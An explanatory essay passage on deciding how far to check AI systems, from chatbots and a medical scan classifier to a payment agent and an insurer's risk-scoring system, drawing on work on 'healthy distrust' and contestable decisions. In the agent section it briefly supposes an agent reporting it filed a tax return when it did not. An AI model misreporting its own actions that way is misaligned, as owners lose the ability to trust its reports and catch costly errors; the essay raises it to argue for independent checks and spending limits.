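Most people can stop checking a chatbot on minor matters quite soon. But they ask it about so many subjects that they rarely build up a record of its accuracy on any one of them. Sixty correct answers about opening hours are no reason to accept its advice about how much paracetamol to give a child. Many of its answers are easy to check, though, for instance by reading the dosing instructions on the packet.

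A medical classifier does one task repeatedly, and doctors often find out later whether it was right, so its developers can collect thousands of results. They need to measure how often the scans it clears belong to patients with the disease, because overall accuracy can mislead. If one patient in 100 has the disease, a classifier that declared everyone healthy would be 99% accurate but miss every case. If a better classifier finds 90% of the cases, about one in 1,000 of the scans it clears will belong to a patient with the disease. With the figures in the table, a second reading of each cleared scan prevents £40 of losses on average and costs £20, so doctors should continue to read them all. If the classifier found 96% of the cases, a second reading would prevent only about £16 of losses, and doctors could read just a sample.

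The classifier's record may also not apply everywhere. A hospital with different scanners or older patients should test the classifier on its own cases before relying on results from elsewhere.

The agent is the hardest of the three to leave unchecked, because it takes actions as well as answering questions. A wrong payment may be impossible to recover, so checking afterwards may reveal the mistake too late to prevent the loss. The agent's own reports are also a poor check if it can say it filed a tax return when it didn't, so the owner should look at her bank statement instead.

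She can do more by limiting what the agent can do than by checking it more often. If it can empty her account, she needs about 9,600 clean cases before she can stop checking, which would take her more than nine years. If her bank lets it pay no more than £500 at a time, and only to suppliers she has approved, she needs about 240. With the limit, she can reasonably leave the agent alone on much weaker evidence, even though it is no more reliable. The bank should also cap the weekly total, since an agent could otherwise make 40 wrong payments of £500 in an afternoon.

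### Healthy distrust

The café owner decides how much to check and bears the loss if she gets it wrong, but often these are different people. Paaßen and colleagues describe a health insurer that uses a system's estimate of a customer's future risk of illness to raise her premium or refuse her cover. They think the customer may be justified in distrusting the system even if independent agencies have certified it.

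Paaßen and colleagues give several possible reasons for a person to distrust an insurer's system that scores her risk. The insurer earns more if the system overestimates her risk, so she may reasonably suspect that it does, even if it doesn't. She may not know enough about how it reached her score. She may also think that no machine should make such an important decision. They call this kind of justified, careful stance "healthy distrust" and argue that it is sometimes worth encouraging.

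The checking rule supports them. If a mistake overcharges the customer by £500, she loses £500, but the insurer loses nothing unless she complains or leaves. For the insurer, then, *L* is close to zero and checking is hardly ever worthwhile. It can therefore be rational for the insurer to leave the system unchecked, and for the customer to distrust it because of that.

As with the biased algorithms for predicting reoffending, she may have reason to distrust the scores themselves as well as the company that uses them.

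Paaßen and colleagues think people can trust and distrust the same system at once. They recommend trusting a system with the tasks its developers trained it for and distrusting it with others. The café owner does this when she lets the agent pay her regular suppliers but negotiates the lease herself. An accurate explanation can help her distrust the agent on the right tasks by showing her where it is likely to fail.

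Too much distrust also leads to mistakes. In a study by Schemmer and colleagues that Buijsman describes, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They then saw the answer of an AI system that was 86% accurate, and were allowed to change their own. When the two answers differed, they kept their own 72% of the time. They ended up 53.9% accurate, no better than people without the system, who were 55.5% accurate. They would have done far better by accepting all of its answers. General suspicion of AI would not have helped them, just as general confidence in it would not help the insurer's customer.

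The customer most needs a way to challenge the decision. On ABC, Baron gives the example of Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency, telling someone that she owes a large debt. If officials used a system they don't understand, they can only tell her that the AI worked it out, which gives her nothing to dispute. Baron doesn't think relying on the system requires an explanation, but he agrees that people need a useful one to contest its decisions about them.

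Buijsman suggests giving AI a smaller role in such cases. Officials could use an opaque system to help them decide, as long as they can explain the final decision without referring to the system. A system might, for example, flag benefit claims that look inconsistent, and an official would then compare the claimant's payslips with what she had declared. If he concluded that she owed money, he could show her which payslip didn't match, and she could correct him if he had misread it.
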